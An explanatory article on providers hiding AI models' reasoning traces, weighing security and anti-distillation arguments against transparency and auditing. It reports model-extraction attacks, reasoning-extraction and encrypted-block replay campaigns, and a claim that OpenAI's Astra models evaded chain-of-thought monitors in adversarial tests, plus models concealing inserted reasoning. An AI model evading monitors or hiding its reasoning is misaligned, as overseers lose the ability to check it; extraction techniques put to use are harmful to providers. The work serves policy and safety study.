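# Hiding AI model outputs for security and the cost to transparency and auditing

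## What is hidden in a model's output, from whom, and by what means

A language model asked to fix a bug or check a contract usually writes long working notes before it answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide these notes from paying customers and give them a summary, an encrypted copy that only the company can read, or nothing. The companies say this makes their models harder to copy and misuse. It also removes a record that users, software developers and outside auditors want when they need to know what a system did and why.

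The working text is usually called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Four parties have an interest in it. The provider is the company that trains the model or serves it to others. An application developer is a customer who builds a product on the model, such as a coding assistant or a help desk, and the user is the person who types into that product. An auditor, such as a regulator, a public institute or a hired assessor, examines the system for someone other than the provider. Output obfuscation, a term from computer security, means that the provider deliberately omits, coarsens, summarizes, encrypts or rewrites the model's output.

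### What a model returns

A provider cannot sell the service without showing users the answers they ask for, so anyone with an account can collect answers and train another model on them. The answers also contain any hazardous content that the provider's filters missed.

The reasoning trace is often much longer than the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers from June 2026, includes a sample usage record in which 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens (words or fragments of words) are reasoning, so about 86 percent of what the model wrote never reached the customer. On harder problems, the hidden part can run to tens of thousands of tokens. A trace reveals the intermediate steps by which the model reached its result, and it can also reveal material that the answer leaves out. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, written for people who host the company's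 openly downloadable models, warns that a raw trace may contain harmful content or repeat instructions that the application developer meant to keep private. OpenAI advises those hosts not to show it to end users.

A tool call is a model's request for software to do something, such as search the web, query a database or edit a file. Tool calls reveal what the system did, including file names and contents. When the tool runs on the application developer's own machines, the provider cannot hide the call from the developer, whose software has to carry it out. The developer can therefore see every action an AI agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools repeatedly) takes but none of its reasoning.

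A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the service then picks one. These token probabilities show how close the alternatives came to being picked and carry information about the model's internals. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. Its entry *Discover AI Model Outputs* covers outputs of this kind, such as the scores behind a classification. A system can often function without returning them, but they appear in logs and in responses to customers, where an attacker can use them to look for weaknesses.

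### Distillation

Most of the worry about copying concerns distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Whoever trains the student sends the teacher many prompts, records the responses, and trains the student to assign them high probability. Companies routinely do this with their own models to get a small model cheaply that behaves much like a large one. Adversarial distillation is the same procedure done without the provider's permission, often through many accounts at once.

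How much a student model can learn from each prompt depends on what the teacher model returns. Let p(v) and q(v) be the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token v at some position. If the teacher returns its probabilities, the student can be trained to minimise −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over the whole vocabulary, so a single position carries information about every token in the vocabulary. If the teacher returns only text, the loss becomes −log q(v\*), where v\* is the one token the teacher emitted. A reasoning trace makes up for some of that lost information by supplying many more positions, including the intermediate steps that a student trained only on answers never sees.

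### From rounded numbers to rewritten text

Providers have several ways to reduce what an output gives away. They run from blurring a number to replacing the text.

The mildest way to hide a model's output is to coarsen it, a method older than chatbots. In the mid-2010s, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML let customers query trained classifiers over the internet. A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and not spam, and these services returned a confidence value with each class. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that these values can be used to copy a model. In a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the confidence p for an input x is 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where w is a list of d weights and β is a single offset. The logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equals w·x + β, which gives a linear equation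 in d + 1 unknowns. An attacker who submits d + 1 random inputs gets d + 1 such equations and can solve for w and β, which make up the entire model.

Against Amazon's live service this took 650 queries and 70 seconds for one model, and 1,485 queries and 149 seconds for another. Decision trees, which classify by a chain of simple tests, do not yield to equation-solving. There the researchers used confidence values as fingerprints for the different paths through the tree, and copied two trees on BigML with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At BigML's lowest rates the larger tree would have cost somewhere between 40 cents and $20 to copy, depending on the customer's subscription. (The victims were models that the researchers had trained in their own accounts.)

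A service can make its model harder to copy by returning only the class, without the confidence value. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked models restricted in this way, their copies still matched the target on more than 99 percent of the input space for several kinds of model, but some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. The effect of rounding the confidence values varied by model type.

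Security catalogues nonetheless list making model outputs less detailed as a defence. MITRE ATLAS calls it "Passive AI Output Obfuscation". CIRCL's *mitre atlas course of action*, a 2024 copy of the catalogue kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, defines it as lowering the fidelity of the outputs that an end user receives, so that an adversary can extract less. PromptRiskDB, another index of the catalogue, suggests showing fewer results, using broader classes, reporting numbers less precisely, or applying randomised smoothing, which averages a model's results over noisy versions of the input. HITRUST, which certifies information security, has a similar draft requirement and gives rounding or omitting confidence values as an example. *ML Output Obfuscation*, from the security vendor Mindgard, also applies the term to limits on input size and token counts. All of this advice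 is meant for classifiers and scores, but the same term is used for hiding a written chain of reasoning, which is a much larger step.

In March 2024, a team led by Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using the token probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned. That layer is a matrix that turns an internal vector of d numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The lists of scores therefore span only d dimensions, however many prompts an attacker sends. By collecting more than d lists, the attacker can find d and then the matrix itself, up to a linear transformation. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

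Summarising goes further than coarsening, because the customer gets different words from those the model wrote. At Anthropic, a separate model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. A summary can mislead readers into taking it for the original reasoning. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's developer guide includes a sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, that is written in the first person and present tense.

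Omission removes the reasoning text and leaves an empty field. Providers also have to guard against customers asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer. On several recent Claude models, Anthropic may refuse such a request, and it labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction".

Encryption usually accompanies omission or a summary. The provider encrypts the full reasoning trace, sends it to the customer's software, and asks for it back with the next request so that the model can continue where it left off. The customer can read no more than if the trace had been omitted, but the text still exists outside the provider's systems, and the provider can decrypt it later.

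Rewriting is the most severe of these measures. The provider changes the output so that a person can still use it but a student model learns less from it. Researchers call this family of methods antidistillation. Unlike an empty field or an encrypted block, rewritten text has no visible gap, so someone who relies on it may not know that the model wrote something else.

### Provider practice since 2024

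OpenAI hid the raw reasoning trace of o1, released in September 2024 as the first widely used model that wrote a long trace before answering. It did the same with its next models. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that o3 and o4-mini expose their reasoning only as a summary, "for safety".

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its reasoning in full. The Claude 4 models, released that May, returned a summary and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. AWS, which resells the models, documents the change in *Differences in thinking across model versions*. In its October 2025 documentation, Anthropic said it summarised the reasoning to prevent misuse. It told customers who needed the full text from a Claude 4 model to contact its sales team, which would grant access in rare cases.

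Anthropic later changed the default from a summary to an empty field during the Claude 4 generation, according to its *Thinking* documentation as of November 2026. By default, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still return a summary, while Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and every model from Claude 5 onwards return an empty field. None of these models has a setting that returns the raw trace.

That last change tightens secrecy only in part, because an application developer can still get the summary by adding one setting to the request. The benefit Anthropic gives for the empty field is speed, since the answer starts to arrive sooner when the server skips the summary. Anthropic bills for the full reasoning either way. Ordinary customers had already lost access to the raw text with Claude 4. But the default still matters, because a developer who never changes it has no summary on file when something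 goes wrong.

OpenAI's position in late 2026 is close to Anthropic's. According to its guide, which by then covers GPT-6.2 Astra, the company does not expose raw reasoning tokens and returns a summary only to developers who ask for one. For OpenAI's latest models, the developer's organisation may first have to verify its identity. What appears to be a staff reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* confirms that o3 sometimes returned no summary even on request, particularly when the request included tools. Developers have the most reason to want an explanation for those requests, because the model is taking actions.

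In June 2026, customers whose data OpenAI did not store had to request the encrypted reasoning block; by November, OpenAI included it by default. The November guide also adds a rule that OpenAI discards the reasoning from earlier in a conversation if the customer switches to another model family, a less capable model, or another organisation or user. OpenAI calls this "one of our safeguards against distillation".

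Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash, describes a similar arrangement. Customers receive only the final output by default, but they can turn on summaries of the reasoning. Every reasoning step comes with an encrypted signature, with or without a summary, and Google charges for the full reasoning.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and read everything it writes. OpenAI's gpt-oss has open weights. OpenAI asks hosts that offer it through a common type of interface to return the raw reasoning trace unless the customer opts out, but says in the same document that its own hosted models will not offer this for now. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had already published R1 in January 2025 with both its weights and its reasoning open to view. A host of an open model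 can still summarise or omit the trace for its own customers, but it cannot stop others from running the same weights and reading the text.

### One request, followed through

Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a coding agent, built on a current Claude model, whose user reports that a login test fails after the site has been up for an hour. The application developer's software sends this report to Anthropic along with a description of a tool that can replace a file's contents.

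The model writes its reasoning on Anthropic's servers. The developer receives a response that starts with a reasoning block, whose text field is empty and whose signature field holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. A tool call follows, with the name of the file to edit, auth.py, and its new contents. The developer's software makes the edit and sends the result to Anthropic along with the unchanged reasoning block. Anthropic's server decrypts the block and gives the reasoning back to the model, which continues.

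Between tool calls, the model may also write a progress update for the person watching, for instance that the retry path never refreshes an expired token. The field for these updates is empty by default too. A beta setting returns a short summary of the update and keeps the reasoning hidden. When the job is done, the user sees the final answer and whatever else the developer chose to display.

The auditor takes no part in this exchange and sees only what the developer or the provider shares afterwards. The developer and the provider hold different information.

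| Part of the output | User | Application developer | Provider | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | From either company |
| Tool calls and their results | If the product shows them | Yes | Yes | From either company |
| Reasoning trace | No | No | Yes, while serving the request | From the provider only |
| Reasoning summary | If the developer requests and shows it | On request | Yes | From the developer, if it requested and kept one |
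| Encrypted reasoning block | Not normally | Yes, but unreadable | Yes, and able to decrypt it | From the developer, but unreadable without the provider's help |
| Number of tokens billed | If the product shows it | Yes | Yes | From either company |

How long the provider can supply its column depends on what it stores. Some customers buy zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their requests and responses. The developer may then hold the only lasting copy of the reasoning, in an encrypted block that the developer cannot read.

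### Seeing, checking and tracing

Transparency, auditability and traceability are different properties, though people who argue about hidden outputs often use the terms interchangeably. An output is transparent if people can see it, auditable if they can check it without taking the provider's word, and traceable if they can link it to the request, the model and the events that produced it.

Suppose the agent makes the login test pass by removing the expiry of login tokens, which leaves the site working but less secure. If the developer logged every request, the name of the model, the tool call and the encrypted block, it can show which request led to the edit, when, and which model made it. The system is therefore traceable, but its reasoning is not transparent, since nobody at the developer's firm can tell whether the model overlooked the purpose of the expiry or noted it and went ahead.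 Auditing that point depends on the provider, because an auditor would need the decrypted trace and some assurance that it is the same text the model originally wrote. Conversely, a programmer who runs gpt-oss on a workstation and reads the trace as it is generated has transparency, but without a log has nothing to trace a month later.

An operator can hide an output from one party and still keep a good record of it. *Input threats*, published by the security non-profit OWASP, advises operators to obscure confidence values, because many attacks rely on detailed outputs. It also advises them to log who used the model, when, and with what inputs and outputs, so that they can reconstruct an incident.

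### Hidden reasoning and unreadable reasoning

A provider that withholds a readable trace can choose to release it later, either to everyone or to a single auditor. A trace that is hard to follow is a different problem, because the model may have compressed its text into a private shorthand or done part of its computation without text, which researchers call latent reasoning.

From outside, encrypted reasoning is easy to confuse with illegible reasoning. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests models on unfamiliar puzzles and games, saw OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write compact symbolic notes to keep track of rules and plans. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model, reasonably argues that this does not show the model had moved its reasoning out of text, because shorthand can be precise and an encrypted block shows only what a customer cannot inspect, not what form the reasoning takes. Only someone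 with the decrypted text can tell whether it is legible. If it is not, a rule requiring the provider to disclose it will give the auditor a text that the provider's own staff cannot follow either.

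## The case for hiding reasoning and other outputs

Providers give four reasons for hiding readable reasoning traces. Three concern safety: a copied model would lack the original's safeguards, a trace can contain hazardous detail, and a trace is more useful to monitors if customers never see it. The fourth is commercial, since rivals could otherwise copy an expensive product cheaply. Providers often present these reasons together, but each justifies hiding something slightly different.

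### Capability without safeguards

The argument providers now press hardest concerns distillation, in which a student model is trained on a stronger model's outputs. They argue that the student acquires much of the stronger model's capability but not its safeguards. If so, anyone who collects enough outputs can build a model that helps with tasks the original would refuse, so the provider should withhold the outputs a student would learn most from.

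Much of what makes a hosted model safe is outside the model itself, such as filters on requests and responses, account bans and identity checks. A student model trained on the hosted model's text cannot learn these. It could learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but someone who asks the teacher only for help with programming will collect very few. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, says in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a distilled model can keep strong coding abilities but learn little or none of the teacher's safety training.

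OpenAI and Anthropic argue that blocking hazardous requests would not be enough, because skills learned from harmless material can carry over to harmful uses. In its November 2026 post *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI warns that a student model trained on ordinary coding and defensive security work may learn skills that also help an attacker. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. It does not describe the experiments or give their results, so readers cannot judge the size of the effect.

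This argument applies to every output, including the answers that a provider has to sell. To justify hiding the reasoning trace in particular, a provider has to show that a student model learns more from the trace than from the answers, tool calls and summaries that customers already receive. OpenAI's internal tests of this had mixed results, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Students trained on the exact traces usually did better after the first round of training. After a further round, they stayed ahead only with the largest computing budget tested.

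Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds a geopolitical version of the argument. It warns that foreign labs could use the copied capabilities for military, intelligence and surveillance purposes, and that if they publish the weights, the capabilities will spread beyond any government's control. The United States also restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which has left China with a large and growing deficit in computing power, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Anthropic argues that distillation lets Chinese labs make up some of that deficit, though it also says that distilling at scale requires advanced chips. This argument has little force when the distiller is in the United States.

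### Hazardous detail in the trace

A model's reasoning may contain dangerous material even when the model refuses a request. For example, if someone asks for help with a pathogen, the model may recall the relevant techniques while working out what the person wants, and leave them in its reasoning trace even though it then refuses. If the provider's safeguards mainly cover the final answer, showing the trace would defeat them, so the provider should hide it.

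OpenAI uses this argument in its post of 30 September 2026, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, where it says that extracting a reasoning trace can reveal information withheld from the final answer. It advises hosts of gpt-oss not to show raw traces to end users for the same reason.

The argument is sound, but it justifies hiding less than the companies hide. It supports withholding traces about weapons or hacking, but not the trace of an agent repairing a login test, unless the provider doubts that its filters can distinguish harmless traces from dangerous ones. A provider could run the same filters over traces that it runs over answers and show customers whatever passes. The argument also doesn't justify hiding traces from an auditor whom the provider trusts with hazardous material.

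### A trace that nobody has to make presentable

OpenAI gave a different safety argument in September 2024, when it announced o1 in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. A company can read a model's reasoning trace for signs of misbehaviour, such as an intention to manipulate the user, but this works only if the model writes its reasoning down unaltered. OpenAI therefore concluded that it must not train the trace to follow company policy or to please users, because a model trained that way might learn to omit signs of misbehaviour. Since an untrained trace may contain things that OpenAI does not want customers to see, the company hides the trace instead of training it.

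The last step is the most open to challenge. A provider could leave the trace untrained and publish it anyway, with a warning, and OpenAI has come close to doing this with gpt-oss. The argument therefore depends on a plausible prediction about commercial pressure, not on how models work. The prediction is that once millions of customers could read a flagship product's traces, complaints about offensive or embarrassing passages would push the provider into training them away.

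Hiding the trace also does not guarantee that it remains a faithful record of the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that its Astra models could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where they were told to try.

### Protecting the investment

The simplest argument is commercial. Training a leading model costs far more than buying its outputs. A rival that trains on those outputs, a practice called distillation, can offer a similar model for less, and the original developer may not earn back what it spent. This gives the developer good reason to withhold whatever makes copying cheaper. Anthropic says that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development. According to The Decoder, Google calls distillation intellectual property theft and says that a single campaign sent its Gemini model more than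 100,000 requests.

OpenAI acknowledged this motive from the start. Its o1 announcement listed "competitive advantage", user experience and monitoring among the factors behind its decision to hide the reasoning trace. Its later posts put more weight on safety. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that unauthorised distillation poses serious safety risks "beyond intellectual property concerns".

These companies would have a commercial reason to hide reasoning traces even if every safety argument failed, so the fact that they hide them is weak evidence that the danger is real. The commercial motive doesn't make the safety arguments wrong.

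### The reported campaigns

Providers support their case with figures on attempted copying. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives the company's account of its main example, from July 2026. Requests designed to extract hidden reasoning began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 of them from more than 4,000 users, and it later found similar prompts across a group of more than 15,000 users. Some operators copied an encrypted reasoning block from one conversation and asked a model in another to transcribe it. OpenAI says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It attributes a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but does not know whether everyone involved belonged to one group.

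OpenAI says the 16,000 requests were attempts and did not necessarily succeed. Tom's Hardware points out in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that the company did not disclose the success rate or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post. The company told his publication that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

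In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and published totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Had Claude write out its reasoning and used the text to train Qwen models |
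| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Forwarded customers' requests to Claude and extracted its reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Forwarded customers' requests to Claude and extracted its reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Used Claude to clean up captured reasoning for training GLM models |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude to make training data |

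In the same report, Anthropic says Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. The requests came from Moonshot customers who thought they were using Kimi. Moonshot allegedly passed them to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The figure counts these relayed requests, so it does not show how many reasoning traces Moonshot obtained. If the account is accurate, even customers who kept careful logs would have recorded the wrong model for those replies.

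All these figures come from the companies that say they were the targets. They counted the traffic and identified the senders themselves, and no outside body has audited the results. Anthropic has described its methods in general terms. In February it said it had matched network addresses and request metadata, and that some of the metadata fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. According to Punto Informatico's *Distillazione non autorizzata*, the NSA, CISA and the FBI have made a similar accusation, that six Chinese companies have carried out illicit distillation for almost two years.

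The accused firms have said little on the record. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed covered them. In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. That denial came before OpenAI and Anthropic published their September accounts, so it does not address them. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's claims, but his article includes no reply.

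Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. The peak that OpenAI recorded came eight days later, so those 16,000 requests cannot have been used to train the released model, which counts slightly in Moonshot's favour. The Moonshot traffic in Anthropic's report began in May, so it could have been used to train the model.

Some independent evidence about K3 comes from researchers at the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk, who recovered hidden traces from American models. Using 90 questions, they gave open-weight models the first few words of such traces and compared the text that followed. For certain prompts, Kimi K3 produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, an open-weight model from the American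 company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers cautioned that their results "cannot causally establish distillation", The Indian Express reports. The DeepSeek result does not contradict Anthropic's allegation if DeepSeek trained the tested model before the traffic that Anthropic observed in July.

### Whether distillation is legitimate

The companies making these accusations do not object to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate", and *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) notes that OpenAI offers it as a service.

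The Frontier Model Forum considers distillation legitimate when it is permitted, as when a company distils its own models or an open model whose licence allows it. The Forum concedes that every extraction method it describes also has harmless uses. For example, a teacher might ask a model to explain how it graded an essay, and so might someone who wants to train a rival grader. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for data analysis with complete and transparent reasoning, which looks ordinary until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Because a single request reveals so little about its sender, a provider that wants to stop unauthorised distillation may prefer to withhold the reasoning trace from everyone, including honest customers.

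Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended distillation in an August 2026 essay. According to The Indian Express, he called it "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works" and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that almost never agrees with him, dismissed much of the essay as self-serving but shared his support for open-source AI, which it considers vital to stopping a few oligarchs from controlling everything.

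A right to learn from another model's outputs would not cover everything Anthropic alleges. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards is fraud whatever the buyer does with the outputs, and so is charging customers for one model while secretly serving them another. It is harder to judge a developer that pays for access honestly and then breaks the terms of use by training on the outputs.

Critics also doubt that AI companies can fairly complain about copying. Fortune (2026) reports that thousands of authors accused Anthropic of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. Anthropic settled the case in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book. This history weakens the company's moral claim to its outputs but doesn't affect the safety argument, because a capable model without safeguards is dangerous even if it was copied from a company that copied others'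 work.

The same reasoning weakens the case for the Forum's reliance on permission. A student model distilled with the provider's consent can also lack safeguards, and so can an equally capable open-weight model built without distillation. How much hiding outputs improves safety therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from distillation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask this before adopting new restrictions. Anthropic maintains that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Its counts of exchanges cannot establish this, because they measure how much text the labs collected, not how much weaker their models would have been without it.

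## The case for disclosure, to everyone or to vetted auditors

Critics of hidden reasoning agree that someone outside the provider must be able to inspect it. Some want every user to see the full reasoning trace. Others would show it only to vetted auditors, researchers and customers, which would keep most of the protection against copying.

### Disclosure to every user

Developers objected as soon as OpenAI released o1. That same day, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that he would pay for reasoning he could not read and could no longer see how a model had handled a complex prompt. He called this "a big step backwards". Developers improve their products largely by changing a prompt and watching what the model does with it. If the model misreads an instruction, the answer shows only that something went wrong, but the reasoning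 trace may show which instruction the model misread.

Providers can reply that summaries now meet much of this complaint. Willison's own command-line tool can display OpenAI's summaries while a prompt runs (Willison, 2026), and that may often be enough to fix a prompt. But developers can't check a summary against the reasoning it describes. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026), which recovered hidden traces from American models, found many summaries that misdescribed the reasoning.

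Asking a model to explain its answer is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted text into models' reasoning and checked whether the models mentioned it when explaining their answers. The insertions reliably changed the answers. Models rarely disclosed extreme insertions, such as a vulgar instruction to avoid Einstein at all costs. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, did so 17.9 percent of the time. Models disclosed plausible-sounding insertions more often, but most still failed to mention them in about half of cases or more. Models may be more forthcoming about reasoning they produced themselves, but a developer without the trace could not tell.

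A customer who insists on reading traces can run an open-weight model instead. Willison quotes a 2026 open letter arguing that such models let a broad community examine the models' behaviour, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Switching to an open-weight model helps only developers whose work does not depend on a closed model.

Leaving commercial motives aside, Panfilov and colleagues think providers should show users the unredacted reasoning on safety grounds, because a large user base would then join the small set of safety researchers who now oversee it. They call this pluralistic monitoring. The idea is plausible because a user knows things that a specialist at the provider does not. The owner of the website in the login example knows whether login tokens were supposed to expire, while someone at Anthropic reading the same trace would have to guess.

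The argument takes up only a paragraph of their paper, and they did not test whether users would notice misbehaviour in a trace. It resembles the claim about open-source software that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Security expert Bruce Schneier notes that openness helps only if people actually study the code and the developers fix bugs promptly. Both conditions are harder to meet with reasoning traces. Thousands of programmers can read the same source file, and one careful reader can protect all of them, but a trace belongs to a single conversation. It usually has one potential reader, who wanted an answer and may never open it. Application developers are better placed, since they could run monitoring software over the traces from all their users.

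A stronger argument for hiding traces than the shortage of readers is that a provider can run an automated monitor over every trace. If OpenAI is right about commercial pressure, publication would only give more people a less informative text to read. Panfilov and colleagues also concede to the providers that there is a benefit in letting a model consider harmful information without passing it on to the user.

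One proposed compromise is to stop encrypting the reasoning traces of older models at some point. Frontier rivals would learn less from a model they have already overtaken, and a company has less reason to polish the reasoning of a model that is no longer its flagship. Some objections would remain, because an old trace can still contain hazardous detail or reveal training methods that the provider still uses. Users would also be overseeing the models that matter least. Even so, releasing a retired model's traces would be an easy way to find out whether users report problems that the provider's monitors missed.

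Panfilov and colleagues also argue that users have a right to know what a system does with their data. An encrypted block can contain a user's passwords or personal details, which the user cannot remove because they cannot read the block. The team found 182 credentials in blocks that people had shared publicly. At a minimum, they want providers to disclose when personal information has entered the hidden reasoning. A provider could respond by deleting the reasoning after each turn, an option that several already offer. Deletion protects the user's privacy without showing anyone the reasoning, but leaves nothing for an auditor to examine.

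### Secret keys and secret designs

Advocates of openness often borrow a principle from computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals its design. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later restated this as "The enemy knows the system being used." Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the principle's history and ask what AI developers can learn from it.

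In a modern cipher, the steps are public and only the key is secret. The key is a random number, commonly 128 bits long, so an attacker who knows every step still has to search 2^128 possibilities, about 3.4 × 10^38. The owner can replace a leaked key in moments, but a leaked design is much harder to replace because every copy of the system uses it. Publishing the design also lets strangers look for flaws before anyone depends on it. The American standards agency NIST picks its ciphers through competitions in which every entrant must publish a full description.

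Hall and colleagues admit that hiding a design helps, since an attacker first has to work out how the system operates, but they object to relying on it. A company that relies on secrecy may feel safer than it is, and it shuts out people who would have reported flaws that exist whether or not anyone publishes them.

Encrypted reasoning blocks illustrate the case for disclosure. As of July 2026, no provider had published a detailed description of its encryption, according to Panfilov and colleagues. The cryptographer Matthew Green had reported in May that the blocks could be reused outside their original conversations, and by his account the providers acknowledged no security implications. Panfilov's team then showed that the flaw exposed the reasoning, and the providers released fixes that stopped the attacks. Outside reviewers might have caught the flaw earlier if the providers had published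 their designs, and doing so would not have revealed any reasoning traces.

But Kerckhoffs's principle does not require a provider to publish its traces. A trace corresponds to the message in a cipher, which is meant to stay secret. When the output is the asset, withholding it is ordinary confidentiality. The comparison is inexact because a trace records one conversation but can also reveal how the provider trained the model. Hall and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with the metrics that developers use to train AI systems. People who know a metric can game it, so disclosing it can make the system less useful. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security. OpenAI argues similarly that a trace is more informative when customers cannot see it.

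Kerckhoffs's principle counts against using secrecy as the main defence. The model that reads the decrypted reasoning also takes instructions from the customer, so the secret depends on the model refusing to repeat what it has read, however good the encryption is. This is why Panfilov and colleagues say encrypted blocks can never be more than "semi-hidden". A provider that leaves hazardous detail in a trace because customers can't see it takes the risk Kerckhoffs warned about. Providers can fairly answer that they also use account checks, filters and traffic analysis, and Hall and colleagues don't object to secrecy as one measure among several.

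Hall and colleagues note that technology companies long opposed openness about security, arguing that it would discourage innovation, but that greater openness does not appear to have crippled the industry. A provider could object that publishing traces would cost an AI company more than publishing a cipher's design costs its maker, because a rival can use the traces directly to build a competing product.

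### Disclosure to vetted parties

Security researchers who find a flaw usually report it to the manufacturer first, wait for a fix and then publish. Many proposals for AI similarly give different people different amounts of information.

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, published by Asimov's Addendum when o3 was OpenAI's leading reasoning model, proposes three levels of disclosure. Businesses that use AI in critical applications would get full reasoning traces. Safety researchers would get enough data to test whether a trace predicts bad outputs and whether a summary matches the trace. Regulators of high-risk systems would get a decision process they can audit.

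Researchers who study "structured access" have described these levels in more detail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes "black-box" access, in which an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs, from "gray-box" and "white-box" access to the model's internals. It adds "outside-the-box" access to material such as logs, source code and training data, which would include stored reasoning traces. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats access to the model, information about it and the time allowed as separate matters. Time matters because an evaluator who has every trace but only two days to read them may learn very little.

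*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes restricting access to AI systems more tightly as they become more capable and potentially harmful. Anyone could use deliberately limited systems anonymously, researchers would register for stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models. Applied to reasoning traces, this would resemble Panfilov and colleagues' proposal, with everyone able to see traces from old models but only a few able to see those from new ones.

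In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the law professor Ignacio Cofone adds a level of disclosure for people who never use a system but are affected by its decisions. His example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care. According to a lawsuit, the company reversed about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Publishing those two figures would not have exposed any code. An AI provider could likewise publish how often its monitors found misbehaviour in reasoning traces without releasing the traces.

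Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe how an auditor might obtain confidential material:

1. Before testing, the auditor writes down the question, the version of the system and the evidence needed to answer it.
2. A separate oversight body checks the auditor's security and decides whether the request is proportionate. The European Union's Digital Services Act already applies a similar test to researchers who want data from online platforms.
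3. The company can object and offer other evidence. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
4. The auditor examines the material in a controlled environment that limits copying.
5. The company and the oversight body receive the full report. The public receives a statement of what the auditor examined, the result and its limits.

If the company withholds something essential, the auditor can report that the evidence was insufficient. Without that option, a company could pass the audit by hiding whatever would have made it fail.

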